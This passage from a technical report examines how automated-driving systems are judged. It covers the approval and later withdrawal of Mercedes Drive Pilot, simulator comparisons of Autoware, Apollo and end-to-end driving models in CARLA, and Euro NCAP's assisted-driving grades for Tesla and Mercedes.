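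These driver models represent someone who never looks at a phone or drives drunk, so they are a stricter standard than the average human driver. But they set no standard for situations outside the three they cover, such as an officer directing traffic by hand.

### What the authority checks

The manufacturer has to provide a short description of the system and a longer technical file, which the authority keeps. A third set of documents, including the hazard analyses and the results of the company's own tests, is confidential and stays with the manufacturer, where inspectors can read it. They check selected hazards rather than the whole safety argument.

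The manufacturer must also set a safety target and show that the system won't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The regulation defines "unreasonable risk" as more risk than a competently and carefully driven vehicle would pose. This definition is clearer than Waymo's public use of the phrase, but it doesn't set a maximum number of crashes per kilometre.

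The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, then runs or witnesses tests on a track. The car must stop for a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and handle cars that cut in. It must also avoid braking hard for something harmless, such as a manhole lid. The authority chooses the speeds and distances, and it must include difficult cases and some where a collision is unavoidable. Even when a collision is unavoidable, the system must not switch off or abruptly change its strategy.

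The authority also simulates a fault in at least one component to see how the car responds, but it doesn't test several failures at once.

Tests on public roads come last. They normally last at least five hours in heavy congestion, plus at least ten in free-flowing traffic if the system is designed for it. They must cover situations such as merging vehicles and changes in speed limit. Roadworks, tunnels and approaching emergency vehicles are only "recommended", and if they don't occur during the test, the manufacturer can provide its own evidence instead.

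### What an approval proves

An approval means the authority was satisfied that the system met the stated requirements within its declared operating conditions. The evidence includes the audit and the manufacturer's own results as well as track tests, but outsiders can't assess the confidential part.

The road tests are also far too short to measure a crash rate. At Drive Pilot's speeds, the normal minimum is about 1,200 kilometres at most. If a car drives *n* kilometres without a crash, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is roughly 3/*n* per kilometre, assuming constant risk. Driving 1,200 kilometres without a crash therefore rules out only rates worse than about one crash per 400 kilometres, which no carmaker would accept. The tests are useful for finding obvious faults, such as braking for no reason.

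An approval also doesn't rank systems, because the result is only a pass or a fail. A system that barely avoids the car cutting in gets the same approval as one that avoids it easily. A robotaxi designed for city streets couldn't qualify however well it drove, because the regulation covers only roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates oncoming traffic.

An approval does, however, help identify the stack. The manufacturer must notify the authority of changes to the approved vehicle type, and the car's event recorder must make it possible to identify the software running at the time of each event. Researchers who study Tesla crashes usually lack this information.

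### How fast, and where

Sources give different speed limits for Drive Pilot because the limit depended on the country and the date.

| Market | Date | Top speed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | On sale from May 2022 | 60 km/h | Heavy traffic or jams on suitable motorway sections |
| California | Permit from June 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Daylight, on designated highways |
| Nevada | Approved in 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Daylight and clear weather, on selected highways |
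| Germany | Approved December 2024, sales planned for early 2025 | 95 km/h | Flowing traffic, under certain conditions |

The 64 km/h limit in many reports is therefore the American one. Mercedes-Benz's *Support speed of up to 95 km/h on German motorways* (2024) announced a limit of 95 km/h in Germany, delivered as a free, software-only update. Regulation 157 requires a car to detect what is ahead at 46 metres for a top speed of 60 km/h and at about 83 metres for 95 km/h, so the original sensors were presumably already good enough for the higher speed. The update also needed a rule change, because the first version of the regulation didn't allow speeds above 60 km/h. The 2023 text allows up to 130 km/h, which Mercedes hoped to reach by the end of the decade.

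California's permit did not allow Drive Pilot to operate in construction zones, heavy rain or heavy fog, or on flooded roads, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2023). Owners had to watch a video about the system before Mercedes would activate it. In the United States, Drive Pilot also needed a car in front to follow, according to ArenaEV.

The German and California approvals also rest on different evidence. In California, the manufacturer certifies that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The California DMV's published requirements include nothing like the German authority's track tests.

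### Who was liable

Mercedes bore full responsibility for crashes while Drive Pilot was engaged, according to 凤凰网. This fits Level 3, since it would be odd to blame drivers for not watching the road when they are allowed to watch a film. But the claim probably simplifies the legal position. Regulation 157 makes the manufacturer responsible for the vehicle's overall safety during the system's lifetime, but national law determines who pays after a particular crash. A court might still blame a driver who ignored a takeover request, or the driver of another car. California required evidence of insurance or a bond for $5 million, which ensures that money is available but doesn't settle who was at fault.

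A court would first need to know whether the person or the system was driving. The regulation requires a recorder that logs when the system switched on and off, when it requested a takeover and why, and whether the driver overrode it, with times accurate to within a second. If a driver pressed the accelerator shortly before a crash, as in the Texas case involving a Tesla, the log should help to show it.

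### What is missing from the public record

The same recorders contain much of the data researchers would want on Drive Pilot, such as how often it requested a takeover and how often drivers failed to respond. Under the regulation, national law governs access to this data. Manufacturers must report critical incidents to the authorities, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish those reports or the test results.

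Mercedes's announcements about Drive Pilot don't include the distance customers drove with it or the number of crashes. In the United States, the Standing General Order should cover serious crashes with the system engaged, but not mileage. Without mileage, even a complete list of crashes can't be used to compare Drive Pilot with Waymo on crashes per mile. An empty list could mean that the system was very safe or that hardly anyone used it.

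### Why Mercedes dropped it

Mercedes confirmed that the revised S-Class, presented on 29 January 2026, would come without Drive Pilot, EVMagz reported. It has since removed the system from the updated EQS too. The company called the removal temporary and cited middling demand and high production costs, according to techyes' *Mercedes drive pilot level 3 scrapped*. Spokesperson Tobias Mueller said the company didn't want to sell a system that offered customers little benefit, and that a better one would follow in two or three years.

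The plan for a replacement has been less consistent. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes would work on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years* said that the S-Class would get Level 3 by the end of the year. In November 2026, however, technology chief Jörg Burzer told Road & Track at a press event that being first with Level 3 had taught Mercedes that new technology doesn't necessarily meet customers' needs, according to IT之家's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶太超前，当下专心搞L2未来直接上L4* (2026). 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026) reports that the company would now concentrate on Level 2 and later go straight to Level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars only after 2030.

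These Chinese reports attribute the system's limited usefulness to its top speed of 64 km/h. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mercedes also gave up the German version, which could drive at 95 km/h in flowing traffic. The price probably mattered too. Drive Pilot cost at least €5,950 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States.

BMW also plans to stop offering its Level 3 system in the 7 Series, and Stellantis has shelved one that it had declared ready, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The article attributes the trend to high costs, narrow operating conditions and infrequent use, and notes that Level 3 gives manufacturers more legal risk. Drive Pilot's withdrawal suggests that a stack can meet a demanding safety standard and still fail as a product. Neither Mueller nor Burzer cited a safety problem, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the system drove badly.

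### The Level 2 successor

Mercedes now promotes MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which can drive to a destination through city streets, changing lanes, turning and responding to traffic lights. It is an SAE Level 2 system, though Mercedes calls it "Level 2++", a level SAE does not define. According to *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* (Langness, 2026), the system has launched in China and is now reaching a first group of customers in California, and Mercedes plans to offer it across the United States by the end of 2027. A separate feature allows hands-free driving on highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h).

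| | Drive Pilot | MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 2 |
| Roads | Suitable motorways | Motorways and city streets |
| Sensors | More than 35, including lidar | Up to 27 in the new S-Class, with no lidar listed |
| Who must watch the road | Nobody, until a takeover request | The driver, at all times |

凤凰网 lists the new S-Class's sensors as ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors. These account for all 27, so none is a lidar. The news aggregator Particle News also reports that the new system drops lidar and uses Nvidia computing. Dropping lidar is consistent with Mercedes's view that lidar is essential at Level 3, because the new system relies on a driver to catch its mistakes.

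Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the new S-Class is built on Nvidia's DRIVE AV software. For the planned Level 4 robotaxi, Soares describes a combination of end-to-end AI and a conventional stack, much like the hybrid that Autoware's developers have proposed. Owners' cars may not run this combination. Mercedes is also testing S-Class robotaxi prototypes in Abu Dhabi with another partner, China's Momenta. A result for "the new S-Class" could therefore refer to quite different software.

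Findings about Drive Pilot mostly don't apply to its successor. If Drive Pilot reliably stopped for a stationary motorcycle in a track test, the lidar might have been the reason. A study of how people respond to a ten-second takeover request wouldn't show how quickly they notice that a Level 2 system is about to run a red light. Conversely, consumer ratings of Mercedes's driver assistance concern Level 2 systems, and a poor performance at a city junction wouldn't be evidence about Drive Pilot, which never drove through one.

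## Running the same simulated scenarios on several stacks

In a simulator, researchers can test two stacks in the same car, on the same road, with the same pedestrian stepping out. Approvals, recalls and court cases don't allow such a direct comparison. But researchers need a copy of the software, so the experiments below use Autoware, Apollo and research models. Applying the results to a Tesla or a Waymo car requires arguing that a failure found on one stack would also occur on another. That argument has several steps, and the experiments show that each can easily go wrong.

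### Joining a stack to a simulator

These experiments all use CARLA. At each step, it generates the data that the car's cameras and lidar would record, and the stack responds with steering, throttle and brake commands. CARLA then calculates how the car would move, updates every road user's position and generates the next set of data. The tests are therefore closed-loop, like Waymo's and Tesla's.

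Autoware and Apollo use their own data formats, so researchers add a program called a bridge, which converts CARLA's sensor data into messages the stack can read and converts the stack's commands back. The bridge can introduce faults. If it loses a message, the car may keep following the last command. If the simulator doesn't wait for the stack to finish its calculations, a slow computer will make the car brake later than it should. If either fault causes the car to hit a pedestrian, the recording won't show that the stack was not to blame.

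Research models such as Interfuser usually need less translation, because their developers trained them in CARLA. This may also give them an advantage, since the test scenes look like their training data.

### What a scenario fixes

A scenario fixes the road layout, the weather, the time of day, and the tested car's starting point and destination. It also sets how other road users behave. They may follow a fixed path at a fixed speed, or they may react to the tested car. If they react, two stacks that start in the same situation will soon face different traffic.

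The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, includes a scenario much like the pedestrian between the vans. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), the car is on a two-lane road, with no other lane between it and the kerb, when a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead and runs across at 3.8 metres per second. A car at 50 km/h can't stop in time, because even with an instant reaction and very hard braking (8 m/s²) it needs slightly more than 12 metres. Interfuser, however, never drives faster than 18 km/h, and from that speed it stops in 2.3 metres. The same scenario is therefore much harder for a stack that drives at normal city speeds.

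### What counts as a failure

A program called an oracle checks each run against a list of rules and gives a verdict. It can detect collisions easily, but the tested stack isn't always at fault. In their study of eight open stacks, Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of accidents found by AV-Fuzzer, a tool that searches for dangerous scenarios. Other vehicles had caused 151 of the 192 accidents. For another tool, DriveFuzz, the figure was 10 of 31.

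Tools can also count one failure many times. Of the 52 accident scenarios that DoppelTest generated, only four were really different. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to vehicles that did not affect what the tested car should do.

An oracle can also pass stacks too easily. If a car reaches a green light and drives through without having to change its speed, the test doesn't show whether the stack obeys traffic lights or ignores them. Li and colleagues therefore argue that a test should force the stack to change what it is doing, while leaving it a safe way to respond.

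### Text2Scenario: four stacks and 368 scenarios

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Scenario*, ran the same scenarios on Autoware, Apollo, Interfuser and Dora-RS, a prototype that relies on cameras alone. They collected 92 written descriptions of traffic situations: 23 from a US government list of typical pre-crash situations, 17 from the Chinese car-safety programme C-NCAP and 52 from testing experts. A language model split each description into elements such as road type, weather and the other vehicles' behaviour. Software then assembled these into a file that CARLA could run. Cai and colleagues got 368 scenarios by placing the situations at different points on CARLA's maps.

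The conversion worked fairly well. GPT-4, the best of the three language models tested, produced a file that ran in 87% of attempts. It took about 55 seconds per scenario, while human experts took more than ten minutes. Fifteen students watched videos of 23 scenarios and rated how well each matched its description, giving an average of 0.97 out of 1.

Each stack received only a starting point and a destination. The software then counted collisions, rule violations such as running a red light, and timeouts. A stack timed out only if it averaged less than a tenth of the speed limit, so it had six minutes to complete a 500-metre route with a limit of 50 km/h.

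| Stack | Rule violations | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 37 | 11 | 19 |
| Apollo | 31 | 23 | 49 |
| Interfuser | 76 | 49 | 60 |
| Dora-RS | 61 | 67 | 50 |

Autoware and Apollo did better than Interfuser and Dora-RS, but the order depends on the measure. Autoware had the fewest collisions and timeouts, and Apollo broke the fewest rules. Interfuser broke more rules than Dora-RS but had fewer collisions.

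The difference between Apollo's 23 collisions and Autoware's 11 could be due to chance. If the two stacks were equally likely to collide and each collision were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The collisions probably weren't independent, because several scenarios came from the same description, which makes the comparison even less certain.

Apollo timed out more often than Cai and colleagues expected. They think the cause may be the third-party bridge between Apollo and CARLA, which can lose its connection. They say a lost connection can also lead to collisions, so the bridge may have caused some of Apollo's 23 collisions, though the totals don't show how many.

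The individual failures are more informative. Apollo hit an unlit motorcycle at dusk. Autoware crossed a solid line as it entered a roundabout. Interfuser clipped another car while overtaking, and Dora-RS hit a parked car's door that had suddenly opened. Each failure suggests a possible cause that a developer could investigate. Cai and colleagues don't give Autoware's release or planner setting, so another team couldn't repeat that run exactly.

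### CCTest: scenarios with a way out

Li and colleagues designed critical configuration testing (CCTest) to avoid collisions that no stack could prevent. Each scenario has only three vehicles. The tested car must give way to a second car approaching at the speed limit, while a third car stands still on the far side of the junction.

The tested car starts at speed *v* and distance *x* from the area where the two routes cross. It can wait safely if it has room to stop:

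*B*(*v*) ≤ *x*

Here *B*(*v*) is the distance it needs to brake to a halt. The researchers choose the starting position so that this condition always holds. The car can also go first, but only if it will be clear of the crossing area in time:

*T* ≤ *x*ₐ / *v*ₗ

*T* is the time the tested car needs to get across while accelerating, *x*ₐ is the other car's distance from the crossing area, and *v*ₗ is the speed limit. If getting across takes five seconds and the limit is 50 km/h, the other car must be at least 70 metres away. The tested car also needs enough room beyond the junction to stop behind the third car.

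The hardest cases are near the boundary where going first becomes possible. The researchers vary the distances around this boundary and check whether the stack makes a safe choice. The approaching car runs the same stack as the tested car, so nobody can blame a collision on different software.

The tests covered four end-to-end systems: Interfuser, MILE, TransFuser and LMDrive, which is based on a language model. The scenarios were merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. All four systems had accidents while merging and at yield signs. Three never changed lanes, even when there was plenty of room.

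### The Leaderboard's score

The same researchers then ran the four systems on the CARLA Leaderboard (version 1.0). Here a stack drives a long route among 100 to 200 other vehicles, with staged dangers along the way. Its score is

*S* = *R* × *P*

where *R* is the percentage of the route it completes. *P* starts at 1, and each incident multiplies it by a penalty: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light, and so on. A stack that completes 90% of the route, hits one car and runs two red lights therefore scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 26.

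| Stack | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| TransFuser | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| MILE | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 |

The columns are four sets of routes for the same Leaderboard. Interfuser came first and TransFuser second on all four, but the order of MILE and LMDrive varied. MILE's score ranged from 10 to 66, so a single score for "MILE in CARLA" would mean very little.

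The formula can also reward a stack for not getting far. On Longest6, LMDrive had the best average penalty factor, 0.81 compared with Interfuser's 0.70. But it completed only 24% of the distance, so it had less opportunity to hit anything. Fault doesn't affect the score either. Of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, other vehicles caused 25. TransFuser caused more of the rest than any other system and still came second overall.

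The two methods found different problems. The Leaderboard recorded no merging accidents for Interfuser, TransFuser or LMDrive, while CCTest found them for every system. But CCTest missed a basic fault in Interfuser. In its traffic-light scenario, the light turns yellow at the start, and the stack must either stop or get across in time. Interfuser got across safely in almost every run. When Li and colleagues then tried a light that was already red, Interfuser drove through that too, so its good results may have come from ignoring the light.

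On the Leaderboard, Interfuser seemed too cautious at red lights. It often stopped in the middle of the road, well before the junction, and waited so long that it ran out of time. In another test in the same simulator, it ignored red lights.

### Crash reports replayed with Autoware

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, tested only Autoware. They started with detailed US crash reports, each with a written summary and a sketch. A language model extracted the road layout, the weather, the vehicles' movements and the traffic violation. Crash reports often leave out exact speeds and positions, so the researchers drew these at random from ranges of values. One crash could therefore produce thousands of slightly different scenarios.

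While Autoware drove, a monitor checked for violations of 11 California traffic rules, such as those on stopping and keeping a safe distance. Across 2,000 variations, the scenarios consistently produced the violations described in the original reports, including running red lights and crossing into the opposite lane. The details extracted from the reports matched a human reading completely for the road and weather, and at least 97% of the time for the vehicles' paths and the rules broken.

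These results are good evidence that the conversion works, but weaker evidence about how well Autoware drives, because the researchers designed the scenarios to reproduce particular violations, and in a two-car crash the other car may have broken the rule. No second stack drove the same variations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they were unusually difficult for Autoware. The scenario format also lists only cars and trucks as road users, so it would have to be extended to describe the pedestrian between the vans.

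### How far the results agree

Autoware, Apollo and Interfuser appear in both Text2Scenario and CCTest, so it is possible to check whether the two methods rank them the same way. These are the shares of CCTest cases in which each stack did something unsafe, from the eight-stack study by Li and colleagues:

| Scenario | Autoware | Apollo | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 18.0% | 0.8% | 6.8% |
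| Changing lanes | Never moved over | 33.3% | 16.3% |
| Yield sign | 61.2% | 55.4% | 65.5% |
| Traffic lights | 16.7% | 27.9% | 6.7% |

The researchers chose these cases to be difficult, so the table doesn't mean that Autoware fails at most yield signs.

The stacks' rankings agree poorly across studies. Autoware had fewer collisions than Apollo in Text2Scenario. In CCTest, it was much worse than Apollo at merging but better at traffic lights. Apollo did well at merging, but it waited unnecessarily in another 12.7% of cases. Interfuser was clearly behind both in Text2Scenario, yet it has the best figure here for traffic lights, even though it also drove through red ones.

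The two studies also differ on whether modular stacks beat end-to-end models. In Text2Scenario, Autoware and Apollo had far fewer failures than Interfuser. Li and colleagues found that modular and end-to-end systems had similar failure rates overall in difficult situations, but the end-to-end systems made more elementary mistakes, such as driving off the road.

The results agree more about which situations are hard. All eight stacks had trouble with yield signs. Seven behaved unsafely in 47% to 72% of cases, and LMDrive failed in almost every case. LMDrive also often left its assigned route in both CCTest and the Leaderboard.

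### Scores from recordings

Testing on recordings takes less work because it doesn't require simulating the sensor data. In open-loop tests like EMMA's, the score is usually the average distance between the trajectory the stack proposes and the one the human driver took.

A good open-loop score can hide bad driving, as Elluswamy noted. Suppose a network always aims one degree too far to the right. At 50 km/h this moves the car 24 centimetres sideways every second. In the recording, the car is back on the human driver's line at the start of every scene, so the error in a one-second trajectory never exceeds 24 centimetres. In a closed loop the errors add up, and unless the network corrects itself, the car will be 1.2 metres off course after five seconds and probably leaving its lane. The score can also be too harsh. If the human driver passed a puddle on the left, a network that would safely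 pass it on the right gets a large error.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared open-loop and closed-loop tests in CARLA and found that two networks with the same prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Choosing better recordings and error measures brought the results of the two tests closer together. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that the planner that best matched the recordings did not drive best. If an open-loop ranking doesn't hold even for the same stacks in a closed loop, it is a poor guide to how different stacks will drive on real roads.

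### "It failed here, so the other would too"

Apollo hit a motorcycle without lights at dusk. Suppose someone concludes that a Tesla running Full Self-Driving would hit it as well. The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The failure was not an artefact of CARLA or of its link to Apollo.
2. Somebody has found the cause.
3. The Tesla shares that cause.
4. Nothing else in the Tesla prevents the collision.

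Artefacts are a serious possibility here, because Apollo's bridge may have been unreliable. Li and colleagues also noticed that CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same situation, so they ran every case five times. In one merging scenario, Interfuser merged safely twice, waited safely once and collided twice, so a single run could have produced any of these results. The simulator isn't the only cause of this variation, since MILE gave the same result all five times in every merging case. The variation was also greatest near the boundary between waiting and going, where CCTest concentrates its cases.

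Changing simulators can affect the result as much as repeating the run. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. Both could expose dangerous situations, but the same scenarios led to notably different safety violations, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently. The map can also affect the result. Li and colleagues report that stacks can pass a test in one place and fail it after the whole arrangement of vehicles is rotated, with every distance and speed unchanged. Autoware's failure in the roundabout is particularly suspect because CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts.

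Finding the cause takes further experiments. Cai and colleagues plausibly attribute the motorcycle collision to poor recognition, but Apollo's perception might have found the motorcycle in time and its planner might have braked too late. To check, a researcher could give the planner the motorcycle's true position and rerun the scenario. If Apollo then stopped, perception was probably at fault. Switching on the motorcycle's lights would show whether darkness mattered.

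Li and colleagues ruled out misjudged gaps in traffic as the reason MILE never changed lanes in their tests. When they removed the approaching car, MILE still did not pass a stationary car, whether it was 10 or 100 metres away. They then removed all the other cars and gave MILE a route in the other lane, and it still stayed where it was. TransFuser's caution at traffic lights came from its low top speed. The junction was 20 metres across and the car had five seconds to clear it, but at no more than 4 metres per second it couldn't reach the junction and cross it in time.

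Whether another stack shares the cause depends on details that a general description leaves out. Interfuser, TransFuser and LMDrive all use the same kind of control module with the same acceleration and braking settings. If those settings made Interfuser stop too late, the other two would probably have the same problem. MILE is also an end-to-end system, but its network controls the brakes directly, so the finding would not apply to it. An outsider can't make this check for the Tesla. Its network and Apollo's perception may both have trouble with dark motorcycles, but they learned from different data, so poor recognition in one is only weak evidence of it in the other.

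Even if stacks share a weakness, something else might prevent the collision. Interfuser has a separate safety module that can slow the car when the trajectory predicted by its network looks dangerous. A stack with radar might detect the motorcycle in the dark. In an owner's Tesla, the driver might brake.

If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The Tesla might still hit the motorcycle for another reason, but then Apollo's failure would not have justified the prediction.

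A prediction about another stack can have better support when many stacks fail in the same situation. All eight open stacks had trouble at yield signs, so it would be surprising if a ninth had none, even though the eight probably didn't all have trouble for the same reason. This inference holds only if the ninth stack is reasonably similar to the other eight. The four end-to-end systems in that group had top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h, so they are poor stand-ins for a commercial car.

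### Half a metre off the path

A controller in the narrow sense is simple enough to work through the argument in numbers. In pure pursuit, the steering angle arctan(*Lk*) depends on the curvature *k* of the arc to the target point. If that point is at a distance *d*, called the look-ahead distance, and at an angle *α* to the car's heading, then *k* = 2 sin *α* / *d* and the steering angle is

arctan(2*L* sin *α* / *d*)

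Suppose *L*, the distance between the axles, is 2.7 metres and the car is driving parallel to a straight path, half a metre to one side of it. Then sin *α* is 0.5/*d*, and the look-ahead distance *d* is the only value left to set. The table also gives the car's sideways acceleration, *v*²*k*, at speed *v* if the steering angle is held constant.

| Look-ahead distance | Steering angle | Sideways acceleration at 18 km/h | Sideways acceleration at 50 km/h |
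|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 6.2° | 1.0 m/s² | 7.7 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0.7° | 0.1 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |

Tripling the look-ahead distance cuts the steering angle to about a ninth. At 50 km/h, the shorter distance produces a lateral acceleration of 7.7 m/s², close to what tyres can manage on a dry road, so the car would lurch towards the path and probably overshoot it. With the longer distance, passengers would hardly notice the correction.

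Suppose a tester reports that a stack using pure pursuit with a look-ahead distance of 5 metres swerves when it is half a metre off its path. A second stack also uses pure pursuit, but with a look-ahead distance of 15 metres, so it doesn't have the short look-ahead that causes the swerve. It is more likely to cut corners, however, because it starts to turn 15 metres before a bend instead of 5.

A third stack with the same code and the same 5-metre setting might still not swerve if its planner starts each new trajectory from the car's actual position, because the controller would never have a half-metre error to correct. A tester who ran the first stack only at 18 km/h, Interfuser's top speed, would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

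Autoware's mistake at the roundabout may have been a problem of this kind. According to Cai and colleagues, the target point suddenly came much closer, and the car then followed too tight a curve and crossed the line. In the formula, a shorter distance to the target also produces a tighter curve. But they don't name the steering method, so this is only a guess.

### Which claims carry over

How far a result carries over also depends on what it is meant to prove. Showing that a failure exists takes the least evidence. A few repeated runs and a check on the bridge are enough to show that one version of Autoware can cross a solid line in a particular roundabout. For any other stack, that result is only a reason to run the same test, and the same may be true for the next version of Autoware.

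Failure rates are probably the simulation results that carry over least well to real driving or to other stacks. They depend on the mix of scenarios as well as on the stack, and most researchers choose the mix for its difficulty. On Longest6, MILE hit pedestrians in 55 of the 116 cases where one ran into the road. To turn this into a rate for real driving, one would need to know how often pedestrians run out 12 metres ahead of a car, and how often a car could have stopped. Estimating the rate for another stack would be even harder.

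A claim that one stack beats another can be more reliable, because both face the same mix of scenarios and some of the simulator's faults affect both. It is most convincing when the gap is large and appears in several tests. Interfuser beat LMDrive by at least 30 points on all four sets of Leaderboard routes, which is hard to dismiss. Autoware's lead over Apollo is much less convincing, because it changes with the scenario and may depend partly on a faulty bridge. Neither result shows how a third stack would perform.

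The claim that a test method can find failures generalises best to other stacks. CCTest found unsafe behaviour in all eight stacks it tested, and Text2Scenario found collisions in all four of its stacks. Both would probably find failures in another open stack, even if that stack failed for entirely different reasons. But a developer can't infer from this which failures to expect, or which method will find the most. In Ghazal and colleagues' experiments, even the car's speed could change how the methods ranked.

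Developers can use these results without knowing how far they generalise. If Apollo hits a dark motorcycle, the team behind another stack can run the same scenario to see whether its own software does too. Outsiders can't run Tesla's software in CARLA, but they can stage a similar scene on a test track, much as researchers have tested cars already on sale with altered traffic signs.

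## Testing finished cars from outside

A test on a finished car uses its real brakes, sensors and warnings, so a faulty simulator or bridge can't cause a failure. But each run takes time and money, so testers usually do only a few.

Safety bodies, journalists and security researchers have all tested finished cars from outside. They measured different things, so the same car can rank near the top of one list and near the bottom of another.

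### How Euro NCAP grades driver assistance

Euro NCAP, a European organisation best known for its crash-test stars, has graded driver-assistance systems separately since 2020. Each car gets two scores out of 100. Safety Backup covers emergencies. It measures whether the car avoids a collision, how it reacts when something blocks a sensor, and whether it stops safely if the driver no longer responds. Assistance Competence covers ordinary driving and has two parts. Vehicle Assistance, *V*, measures how well the car steers and controls its speed. Driver Engagement, *D*, measures how well the system informs its driver, checks their attention and cooperates when they steer.

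Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) combines the two parts like this:

Assistance Competence = min(*V*, *D*) 

Points for good driving therefore count only up to the level of *D*. The reasoning is that drivers are more likely to stop watching when a system does more, so the system must also do more to keep them attentive. Euro NCAP then adds Assistance Competence to Safety Backup. A car needs a total of 160 for "Very Good", 140 for "Good" and 120 for "Moderate".

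To test steering, testers have the car drive through an S-bend at 80, 100 and 120 km/h. To test adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, they have the car approach stationary, slower and braking targets. They also have a target cut in front of it, and have the vehicle ahead swerve away to reveal a stopped car.

Another test imitates a driver steering round a pothole. At 72 km/h, the tester moves the wheel smoothly one way and then the other over four seconds, three times with steering assistance on and then three times with it off. The car loses points if the wheel is much harder to turn with assistance on, or if the system switches off because the driver steered.

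### Tesla and Mercedes under the same rules

Euro NCAP graded Autopilot on a Model S in June 2025 and Mercedes's DISTRONIC system on a C-Class in October 2024. DISTRONIC is a Level 2 system, not Drive Pilot, and the Tesla grade doesn't cover Full Self-Driving. These are the results from Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) and Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz C-Class Active Distance Assist DISTRONIC* (2024):

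| | Autopilot | DISTRONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 40 of 40 | 38.3 of 40 |
| Speed limits | 21.1 of 25 | 19.8 of 25 |
| **Vehicle Assistance** | **96.1** | **93.1** |
| Information for buyers | 10 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Display of system status | 14.9 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Driver monitoring | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Cooperation with the driver | 1 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
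| **Driver Engagement** | **30.9** | **85.0** |
| **Safety Backup** | **94** | **97** |
| **Grade** | **Moderate** | **Very Good** |

The Tesla got full marks for steering and avoided a collision in every cruise-control scenario. If Euro NCAP had graded the cars on the sum of Vehicle Assistance and Safety Backup, the Tesla would have scored 190.9 points and the Mercedes 190.3. Their grades differ only because of Driver Engagement.

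The Tesla's grade contains almost no information about how well the car steers. Autopilot would have received the same grade if it had driven far worse and scored only 31 for Vehicle Assistance.

Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) explains where Tesla lost points. The name "Autopilot" and the marketing suggested full automation, although the handbook described the limits correctly. The steering resisted a driver who tried to override it, and then the system switched off. The car checked that the driver's hands were on the wheel but didn't use its cabin camera to check where the driver was looking.

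These are reasonable things to measure in a Level 2 system, and weak attention checks were one of the plaintiffs' main complaints in the Benavides trial. But a "Moderate" grade doesn't mean that the car wanders out of its lane, and it isn't a rating of the company's cars as a whole. In the separate star ratings for 2025, the Mercedes CLA performed best, and Euro NCAP put Tesla "only fractionally behind".

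Two cars can also get the same grade with very different scores for Assistance Competence and Safety Backup, so comparing them requires both scores. BYD's ATTO 3 originally scored 55 for Assistance Competence and 35 for Safety Backup. Euro NCAP (2024) reported that it responded badly to stationary vehicles and that, if the driver stopped responding, it eventually stopped steering while keeping its speed. After an over-the-air update, the same car would score 60 and 72, according to Euro NCAP's *BYD improves Assisted Driving system* (2025). That makes it "Moderate", the same grade as the Tesla, which scored 30 and 94.

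### Names, covered cameras and new rules

The 2026 protocol gives a system ten points for a name that includes "assist" or a variation of it, none for a name that includes a term such as "auto", "pilot" or "self-driving", and five for any other name. Full Self-Driving would presumably earn all ten under its new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving, without any change to the software. But ten more points would not have lifted Autopilot's 2025 rating above "Moderate".

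In the sensor test, testers cover a camera or radar while the system is driving. The scores also need careful interpretation, because a car gets most of the points if the system switches off within two minutes, and at 30 km/h it can drive a kilometre with a covered sensor in that time. Autopilot got full marks for sensor failure in 2025, but NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cars fail to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded their cameras.

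These findings are compatible. A covered lens is easier to detect than a low sun, and NHTSA's investigation concerns FSD. Euro NCAP also lists a radar among the sensors it blocked, so this Model S may have had different hardware from the cars in the crashes.

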